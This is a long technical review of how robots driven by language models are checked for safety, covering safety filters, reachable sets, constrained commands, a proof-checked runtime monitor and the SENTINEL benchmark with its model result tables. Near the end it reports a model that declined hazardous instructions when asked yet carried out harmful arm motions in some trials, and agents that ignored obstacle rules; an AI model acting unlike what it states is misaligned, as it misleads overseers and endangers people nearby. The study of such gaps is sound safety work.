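For each sequence of steering and speed commands, the filter finds the smallest margin along the way. V is the largest of these. If three sequences have smallest margins of 0.1, 0.4 and −0.2, then V is 0.4 and the second sequence is the safest. If V is zero or less, the filter has found no safe way to continue.

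The software can't try every sequence, so it samples 50, keeps the best, and samples again around it. The simpler of two versions uses the planner's own command as long as its predicted margin stays above 0.25. Otherwise, the robot follows the safest sequence found. The other version looks for the safe command closest to the planner's, which makes the robot slow down more smoothly but takes 10 milliseconds instead of 2.

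The value 0.25 matches the robot's radius in metres, but some margins are speeds in metres per second. Taken literally, the simpler version would step in when the robot is within 0.25 metres per second of a speed limit, so a robot with a limit of 0.5 metres per second could use only half its allowed speed. This errs on the safe side, but it is an odd result of using the same number for distances and speeds.

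Feng and colleagues tested 22 rules in simulated homes and gardens, with five runs for each. The table compares their filter with one that only avoided obstacles.

| Kind of rule | Example | Obeyed with the language filter | Obeyed with obstacles only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep out | avoid the swimming pool | 100% | 25% |
| Don't go beneath | avoid going beneath the table | 100% | 80% |
| Keep a distance | stay away from chairs | 100% | 0% |
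| Go slowly | move slowly on the carpet | 93% | 17% |
| Several rules | avoid the table and move slowly on the carpet | 93% | 33% |
| Hints | "Fruits can fall from the trees" | 100% | 0% |

The robot always obeyed the hints, but it reached its goal in only 60% of those runs. In the rest it ran out of time, either because the software had marked too large an area as forbidden or because the filter kept overriding the planner. When given several rules at once, it obeyed them and reached its goal in 73% of runs.

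GPT-4o filled in the form with the correct rule in 52 of 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight, but the test covered only 12 instructions. In a real office, a small wheeled robot obeyed an instruction not to go under a standing desk, while the robot that only avoided obstacles tried to take the shortcut beneath it.

The filter does not formally guarantee lasting safety. It checks only a short time ahead, and its 50 samples can miss a safe sequence that exists. The simulations also used perfect sensors, and nothing but the robot moved.

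### How long a new rule takes

An earlier system, described in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2025), offers a stronger guarantee but takes longer to add a new rule. It computes every state from which the robot would end up in a forbidden area whatever it did. For example, if a rug is forbidden, a robot facing it and too close to turn in time is in such a state. The calculation also allows for disturbances up to a fixed size, such as slipping wheels. Before the robot enters one of these states, the filter takes over and steers it away.

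When someone says "Don't drive over the rug", a vision-language model draws a box around the rug in the camera image. The software projects the box onto the floor and adds it to the forbidden area. It then recomputes the dangerous states, starting from the previous solution to save time, because adding the rug affects only the states near it.

In one simulated test, this update still took about three seconds. A robot moving at one metre per second, the top speed in the simulation, would cover three metres in that time. When the researchers gave the rule 12 seconds into the run, the robot couldn't completely avoid the forbidden area and could only leave it as fast as possible. It would make sense to stop the robot, or at least slow it down, as soon as someone states a new rule.

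The researchers tried the system in two simulated rooms and with a real robot that had to avoid an area surrounded by caution tape. In all three tests, the full system was the only one to obey both the spoken rule and the ordinary rule against collisions. With the forbidden area on its map but no filter, the planner still caused a collision in one simulated room and drove over the rug in the other. Obeying the rule about the tape lengthened the real robot's trip from 18 seconds to 26.

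The wording also changed the size of the forbidden area. The system marked 0.83 times the correct area when given a rule about "floormat and weights", but four times the correct area, covering most of the room, when given one about "exercise station". Feng and colleagues later combined this way of marking objects with their own filter for comparison. With rules about keeping out of an area, the robot ran out of time in 45% of runs because the marked area was too large. Even with too much area marked, it obeyed the rule in only 70% of runs.

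Both systems deal with rooms and objects that stay still, so neither would stop an arm from hitting someone. A robot near people would also need a check that accounts for how people move.

### Reachable sets from recorded motion

The methods so far need a mathematical model of how the robot moves, and their guarantees are unreliable if that model is wrong. *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues, 2025) computes reachable sets from recordings instead. It also gives the language model unusually direct control. GPT-4o receives the robot's position, its distance measurements and the goal, and returns speeds and turning rates for the next few steps.

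The researchers first recorded 600 steps of the robot driving in an empty space. For each step the LLM proposes, the software fits a simple linear model M to these recordings and predicts the next reachable set from the current set R and the command u:

R_next = M(R, u) + W + Z_L + Z_ε.

The plus signs mean that each term widens the set. W allows for random disturbances, Z_L for the largest errors of the linear model on the recordings, and Z_ε for how differently the robot might behave between the recorded points. The final set is deliberately too large, so that it always contains the robot's true position.

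If the set touches an obstacle, the software adjusts the commands step by step to move the set away. If it can't find a safe adjustment in time, the robot follows its previous safe plan, which ends in a stop. The safety proof uses the same reasoning as the one for the arm with a stop attached to every stretch. The robot starts in a safe state, and at every later step it has either a new safe plan or the old one.

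The proof assumes that the obstacles don't move, that the robot detects all of them immediately and can brake to a stop within a fixed number of steps, and that the recordings cover its behaviour well enough to set the margins. A person reaching for something is a moving obstacle, so the proof doesn't apply. Hafez and colleagues point to other methods for moving obstacles but don't include them.

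In simulations with three or five obstacles and plans of three to ten steps, the robot had no collisions. The check took between 0.04 and 0.22 seconds, while GPT-4o could produce at most 1.5 plans per second, so the language model was slower than the check. A small car in a laboratory also reached its goal without hitting the boxes in its way. The researchers told GPT-4o to choose a speed of at least 0.1 metres per second because it otherwise tended to output zero.

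### Commands with a fixed form

Software can prevent a language model from sending speeds at all, instead of correcting the ones it sends. In *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (Hong, Wei and Zhang, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4 can use only a few commands, such as picking up an object or pouring into a container. Each field in a command accepts only a certain type of value. The model names objects and may set a few values, but it never chooses a position or a path for the arm.

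For "Pour the water into the cup on the right", the pouring command contains the target cup, the tilt angle and the duration. Software checks it in three stages before planning any motion:

1. Are all the fields there, and does each contain the right type of value?
2. Are the tilt and the duration within their limits?
3. Is the named cup among the objects that the camera has found?

A command that passes goes to a fixed motion template. To pick up a cup, for instance, the arm approaches it, closes the gripper, lifts the cup and moves back. A motion planner fills in the path, and the software replays the whole motion in a 3D model of the scene. The arm moves only if it can reach every position without hitting anything in the model. If the instruction is ambiguous, the language model can look at the scene or ask the person, but it can't move the arm until it has an answer.

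Hong and colleagues tested the system by running four pouring tasks ten times each on a real robot arm. It succeeded in 72.5% of the trials, compared with 50% for a hand-written script and 47.5% for the same language model without a fixed order of actions. The script did slightly better on the simplest task, succeeding nine times while the system succeeded eight times. In the most cluttered scene, the system succeeded six times and the script succeeded once.

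Retrying mattered most. Without it, the success rate fell to 25%, because many failures were temporary, such as choosing a grasp the arm couldn't reach from its current position. Another attempt often found a grasp that worked.

These results give little indication of how many accidents the collision check prevented, because the researchers tested versions of the system without other parts but none without the check.

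The check also missed a collision in a separate test, where the arm put fruit into a bowl in nine out of ten trials. In the tenth, the software misjudged the position of an object near the edge of the camera's view, which made its 3D model wrong. The motion was free of collisions in the model, but the arm hit something on its way to the grasp.

The software represents objects as cylinders and doesn't use feedback to correct the motion while the arm is moving. If someone put a hand between the cups after the check, this system wouldn't adjust the path. The arm would still need a safety controller that detects people.

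### A monitor with machine-checked proofs

Software that watches for people can itself contain mistakes. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) describes a runtime monitor written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The proofs cover the same code that runs, so nobody has to show separately that the program matches a verified design.

The monitor's inputs are the distance between person and robot, the robot's speed, the contact force, whether a person is present, and whether there is an emergency signal. The monitor compares the distance, speed and force with four thresholds: a warning distance, a shorter stopping distance, a maximum speed and a maximum force. It then assigns one of four risk levels and chooses an action.

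| Risk | Cause | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | no threshold crossed | continue |
| Warning | person within the warning distance, or robot too fast | slow down |
| Danger | person within the stopping distance, or too much force | protective stop |
| Emergency | emergency signal | emergency stop |

If several causes apply, the highest level counts. Harsher actions are always permitted, so the monitor could stop the robot even when the risk is "safe". Rashid proves three main results, for any thresholds and any measurements:

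- The monitor never chooses an action that the policy forbids at that level of risk.
- It lets the robot continue unhindered only if it has rated the risk as safe.
- It always chooses the mildest action that the policy permits.

The proofs rule out programming errors such as a forgotten case that lets the robot carry on after an emergency signal. They don't show that the thresholds are sensible or the measurements correct. Someone could set both distances to zero, and all three theorems would still hold while the arm moved right up to the person. If the sensors miss the person, the monitor can rate the situation as safe and still satisfy every theorem.

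The monitor's stopping threshold is also fixed, whereas the distance in ISO/TS 15066 depends on how fast the robot and the person move and how long the robot takes to stop. With a threshold of 40 centimetres, the arm on the beginner settings would only just stop before the person reached it, if the measurements were perfect. On the expert settings it would need at least 56 centimetres, unless the warning had already slowed it enough. An engineer has to work out the right threshold for the particular arm and check that the robot carries out the monitor's commands in time.

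Rashid ran the monitor on seven made-up situations from an assembly job, and it responded as intended in all of them. In one, the person was at a safe distance but the contact force was too high, and the monitor ordered a protective stop. The monitor hasn't yet run on a physical robot or with live sensor data.

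## Errors that survive a passed check

Suppose a parent asks a home robot to make tea for a visitor and adds, "Never leave anything hot where the little one can reach it." The robot plans to boil water, make the tea, put the kettle back, carry the mug to the living room and put it on the sideboard. Software turns the rule into a formula, checks the plan against the formula and accepts it. The tea could still scald a child, for at least five reasons.

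### A mug of tea that passes the check

The first possibility is a wrong formula. A translator might write

G (hot(mug) → ¬on(mug, coffee_table)),

which rules out one place for one object. A plan that puts the mug on the arm of the sofa would pass. *When the World Is the Test Suite* gives figures for a similar kind of translation, in which GPT-4o, by now an old model, turned descriptions into problems for a planning program. Of these problems, 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. For roughly seven in ten, a planner could have solved the wrong problem without any sign of trouble.

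A better formula would be

G (hot(x) → ¬in_reach(x))

for every object x. Now the software has to work out who "the little one" is. If the family has a baby who crawls and a toddler who climbs, and the software picks the baby, everything above knee height counts as out of reach. The logic is right and the plan satisfies it, but the rule protects the wrong child.

If the software picks the toddler, the result depends on the world model. The model may list the sideboard as too high for her even though somebody has since pushed a footstool against it. Quartey points out that the robot can also make its own map out of date by moving things. Even an up-to-date map simplifies the scene. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a review of robots that handle objects over many steps, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) warn about planners that reduce a cluttered scene to a yes-or-no statement such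 as "reachable". Such a statement leaves out what a toddler can climb and how long she has, both of which affect what she can reach.

The fourth error is leaving out an effect of an action. In the planner's model, the only effect of putting the kettle back is that it stands on the counter. The model omits the cord, which now hangs over the edge where the toddler can pull it. The kettle is out of reach in every predicted state, so the plan passes the check.

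Finally, the motion can depart from the plan. If the toddler runs towards the arm while it carries the mug, the arm brakes hard. With Text2Interaction's expert settings and the mug 0.8 metres from the joint, the mug would slow down at 20 × 0.8 = 16 metres per second squared. If it kept slowing at that rate, the surface of the tea would tilt by arctan(16/9.8), or about 58 degrees. The stop lasts only about a tenth of a second, so the tea wouldn't tilt that far, but a full mug would probably spill. With the beginner settings, the same calculation gives a tilt of about 9 degrees. A check with reachable sets can guarantee that the arm stops before it touches the child, but not that the tea stays in the mug.

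These errors add up over many errands. If each of the five assumptions held 99% of the time, independently of the others, about one errand in twenty would depend on at least one false assumption. Most of those errands would still end well. For example, a footstool by the sideboard matters only if the toddler climbs it before the tea cools.

### Testing rules at three levels

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SENTINEL*, tested where such errors arise. Experts labelled kinds of household objects, such as liquids, fire sources and dangerous appliances, and wrote rule templates with blanks for them. In a scene with a candle and a towel, one template becomes

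G (on(candle) → ¬next_to(towel, candle)),

where "on" means that the candle is lit. The researchers then tested language models at three levels:

1. **The rule.** The model translates a rule from English into LTL, and software checks whether the result is logically equivalent to the experts' formula.
2. **The plan.** The model writes high-level plans for 91 long tasks in VirtualHome, five plans per task, and software checks them against the formulas.
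3. **The trajectory.** The model carries out 211 tasks in AI2-THOR, a simulator with more physical detail, and software checks the states that occur. There are 120 short tasks, some with a single action such as switching on a microwave, and 91 long ones.

A language model can respond differently to the same prompt, so the researchers ran each task in AI2-THOR five times. The software combines the five runs into a tree. They all start in the same state, share a path while they pass through the same states, and branch where they diverge. If three runs of the tea errand took the mug to the sideboard and two took it to the coffee table, the tree would have one trunk that splits into two branches where the runs diverge.

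To check the tree, they use computation tree logic (CTL), which adds two symbols to the operators of LTL. A means "on all branches" and E means "on at least one branch". The parent's rule becomes

AG (hot(mug) → ¬in_reach(mug)),

so the mug must be out of reach in every state on every branch while it is hot. EF served would mean that at least one branch gets the tea to the visitor. The software works through the tree and returns any branch that breaks a rule, here the one that ends at the coffee table.

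For a safety rule like this, checking the five runs separately would give the same verdict. The tree saves time because the software checks the shared trunk only once. With 100 runs, checking the tree took 0.82 seconds instead of 18.

The verdict covers only the runs in the tree. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of ten, five runs won't show it 59% of the time. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that their method detects violations but can't guarantee there are none.

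The table shows the results for the six models they tested at all three levels.

| Model | Formula correct | Plan safe | Run safe | Run safe and successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 89.9% | 67.3% | 51.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4% | 91.9% | 55.0% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5 | 51.4% | 73.9% | 53.6% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 84.5% | 96.5% | 34.9% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% | 86.5% | 30.7% | 15.2% |
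| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.1% | 91.2% | 26.9% | 11.1% |

Most failures appeared at the trajectory level. About one in twelve of Claude Opus 4.7's plans failed the safety check, but almost half of its runs did. The models also ranked differently on safety during runs than on translating rules and planning. DeepSeek V3.1 was the best at both translating rules and planning, yet only about a third of its runs were safe. GPT-5.5 came fourth on both and had the safest runs. At least among these models, skill at translating rules and planning was a poor predictor of safety in the simulated room.

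The drop from plans to runs is not a direct comparison, because the two levels used different simulators and tasks, and some rules for the runs included distances. But individual cases show how a plan that looks safe can go wrong. In 20 tasks, the robot had to move a lit candle while keeping it at least half a metre from anything flammable. GPT-5 never finished the task safely in 100 attempts. In one attempt, the robot carried the candle past a towel. The language model outputs only a target position, and a separate program finds the shortest route without applying the rules.

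The researchers tried adding a reflex that put out the candle whenever something flammable came into view nearby. The reflex still failed in most of the candle tasks, partly because it couldn't react to a towel outside the camera's view. It would also put out a candle that somebody wanted for light.

In another case, the robot picked up a wine bottle and then opened an overhead cabinet, which hit the bottle. Reversing the order might not help, since the open door could then be in the way of the bottle.

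GPT-5's runs were safe in 86.4% of short tasks but only 10.3% of long ones. When the model received a camera image after every step and chose one action at a time, the figure for long tasks rose to 41.4%. Gemma 3 27B had the highest overall safety score, 77.3%, but completed less than a third of its tasks. It mostly avoided harm by getting little done, since on long tasks it was safe 87.6% of the time but successful only 4.8%.

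When translating rules into formulas, GPT-5 matched the experts' formula for 99.3% of the rules about order, but for only 36.7% of the rules that forbid a state. Conditional bans, such as keeping paper away from a stove that is on, were the hardest. Some mismatches may be harmless. For example, a formula with next_to(candle, towel) instead of next_to(towel, candle) might count as wrong even though it means the same thing. Plans could also be safer than the translation results suggest, because the planners received the experts' formulas rather than their own.

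The experts' formulas also have problems. One is meant to require a robot to cut something after it picks up a knife, but it uses the operator X ("in the next step"), so a robot that first carried the knife to the chopping board would violate the formula. In another example, the goal is for the oven to be on at the end, but a rule requires it to go off eventually. If "eventually" means before the plan ends, no plan can satisfy both.

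### Do rules in words reduce physical harm?

Zhan and colleagues also ran four models in AI2-THOR with and without the safety rules in the prompt. The rules were in linear temporal logic (LTL), not English, but the comparison shows how a model handles a rule that is only given in its prompt.

| Model | Safe, no rules | Safe, with rules | Safe and successful, no rules | Safe and successful, with rules |
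|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 40.3% | 53.6% | 22.9% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.4% | 34.9% | 21.0% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.5% | 30.7% | 20.1% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26.2% | 26.9% | 19.6% | 11.1% |

The rules clearly helped GPT-5. They made the other three models' runs slightly safer but reduced the share that were both safe and successful. Rules in the prompt had improved the plans of all four models, and ordinary English worked almost as well as LTL, but much of that benefit was lost when the robot carried out the plans. This may change with better models. GPT-5.5, given the same kind of prompt as GPT-5, raised the share of safe and successful runs from 30.8% to 51.7%.

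A model's actions can also differ from what it says about a danger. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes a test in which researchers asked GPT-6 Astra whether it would carry out 15 hazardous instructions on a real robot arm, and it declined all of them. When it controlled the arm's joints directly, it refused none and completed the harmful task in four of 15 trials. In another study, coding agents told to avoid obstacles still knocked them out of place in most episodes. One agent mentioned the obstacles in its written reasoning but ignored them in its plans.

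Rules seem to work better when separate software enforces them. The same review covers LEASH, which checks the task, then each proposed action, and then each pouring or gripper-opening movement just before it happens. A separate model performs these checks using a single safety policy. In 92 simulated tasks, LEASH cut the rate of harm from 11.23% to zero with GPT-6 Astra as the planner, and from 61.23% to 12.68% with GPT-6 Luna. All four planners tested safely completed a larger share of tasks with LEASH, so the improvement didn't come just from refusing to act.

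Contact forces are a harder problem. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reviews work on tasks that need sustained contact, such as cutting vegetables, inserting a peg or massaging a person. Safety in these tasks partly means limiting how large a force gets and how quickly it rises, and the limits can differ between surfaces. An instruction like "do not exceed 5 N on cable" therefore has to become a formal constraint that the software enforces during contact.

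If the cable and the surface under it have a combined stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, an arm that aims one millimetre too deep adds 10 newtons of force, twice the limit. This can happen even when the model has repeated the instruction correctly and produced a reasonable plan, because the force depends on the controller, the stiffness and a position error that may be too small for the camera to show.

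Zhang and colleagues find that models still misjudge forces, regions and tolerances, and that recordings of contact failures and near misses are scarce. The physics also changes abruptly when a tool goes from moving freely to hitting, sticking or sliding, so a proof that holds before contact may not hold during it.

An experiment could measure the effect of a rule given in words by having the same arm do the same task with no rule, with the rule in the prompt, and with the rule enforced by the force controller, while sensors record the peak force each time. SENTINEL didn't measure forces, and the test with GPT-6 Astra compared a question with an action rather than trials with and without a rule. Without such measurements, a robot's compliance with an instruction given in words is weak evidence that it will press gently enough.

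### What a pass can establish

Kim and colleagues distinguish three kinds of evidence. Formal evidence is a proof within a stated model, statistical evidence is a bound on the probability of a failure, and empirical evidence is a record of what happened in tests. They stress that evidence from one layer doesn't carry over to another, so verifying a plan doesn't show that contact will be safe. The table applies these distinctions to the main checks and to the tea.

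| Check | What a pass shows | What it assumes | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation with a calibrated error rate | formulas are right at the stated average rate | new commands resemble the calibration commands | an unusual rule gets the wrong formula |
| Plan against a formula | every predicted state obeys the formula | the formula, objects, map and action effects are right | the footstool or the cord |
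| Motion against reachable sets | the arm can stop before contact | sensors detect people, and speeds and braking stay within their limits | the tea spills |
| Simulated runs | no violation in those runs | the simulator resembles the home, and the runs include the rare failures | the simulator has no cord |
| Language model as judge | the model reported no problem | the problem is visible and the model recognises it | the judge overlooks the footstool |
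| Runtime monitor | no measured limit was crossed | the sensors are right and the robot can react in time | the toddler reaches the mug after the robot leaves |
| Trials on a real robot | no harm in those trials | later errands resemble the trials | the furniture changes |

Some of these assumptions have failed in tests. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports an audit of seven simulation benchmarks that found 22 bugs. When the robot knocked a bottle off the table, one benchmark counted the bottle as placed in a bin. In another study, robot programs succeeded in 72 of 80 trials in simulated copies of real scenes and in 62 of 80 on the real robot. Simulation was still useful, but it overestimated how often the programs would succeed.

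Task success is also a poor substitute for a safety check. In SafeVLA-Bench, which the same review covers, learned controllers completed more than 90% of tabletop tasks but were unsafe in 18% to 28% of episodes. In a simulated kitchen, 38% to 56% of successful runs broke at least one safety rule.

Trials on real hardware come closest to testing for the harm people care about. But Kim and colleagues note that evidence from monitoring or contact often applies only to one robot with one set of sensors. A new gripper could require repeating the tests.

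### The case for explicit assumptions

Defenders of formal checks can accept all this and still argue that the checks are worth having. A robot controlled by a single neural network also depends on understanding the request, finding the right child and predicting what its actions will do, but it doesn't expose those assumptions in a form that anyone can test separately. Quartey argues for explicit representations partly for this reason. He asks three questions that each need different evidence: whether the robot understood the person, whether its actions had the intended effects, and whether its stored model of the world still matches reality.

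In the tea example, the robot could show the parent which child it has linked to "the little one" and which surfaces it has classified as out of reach. Before putting down the mug, it could check for new furniture beside the sideboard.

Two systems in Quartey's dissertation predict the effects of a robot's actions. REALM keeps a three-dimensional scene and predicts how the robot's actions change it, so the next instruction starts from an updated map. If someone else moves a footstool, the robot would still need to observe the scene again. PACTS trains skills to produce both movements and predictions of their results, such as whether the robot will be holding an object. A planner can use these predictions to detect that an action isn't working and choose another. But Quartey is clear that the predictions are not independent measurements, so a skill could predict a firm grip on a mug and still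 drop it.

SENTINEL provides some evidence that explicit rules make errors easier to fix. Zhan and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.7 revise its behaviour up to three times, using either the rule violations that SENTINEL found or comments from another copy of the model acting as a judge. Both kinds of feedback improved task success by similar amounts (11.3% and 12.3%), but safety improved by 10.8% with SENTINEL's feedback and 5.2% with the judge's. The judge correctly recognised 95% of the safe runs, but for nearly 83% of the unsafe ones it either missed the danger or blamed the wrong thing.

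In one task, a metal spoon was already inside the microwave. With SENTINEL's feedback, the agent took the spoon out on its second attempt, while with the judge's feedback it left the spoon there all three times. This comparison favours SENTINEL somewhat, because the same formulas were used to generate its feedback and to decide which runs were safe. The researchers also ran a safe and an unsafe plan on a real arm, with an aluminium can in the microwave. This showed the rule describes a real hazard, but one pair of plans is too few to establish how well simulator results transfer to real robots.

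Assumptions are easiest to monitor when somebody has written them down. A robot can check for a footstool if its software represents footstools and what children can climb. The kettle's cord is harder to monitor because the action model doesn't include it, so the robot has no prediction about the cord to compare with the camera image. A partial remedy would be for the robot to compare the whole scene before and after each action, and to stop or ask about any change its model didn't predict. It might then notice the cord, but it might also ask about harmless changes, such as new crumbs.
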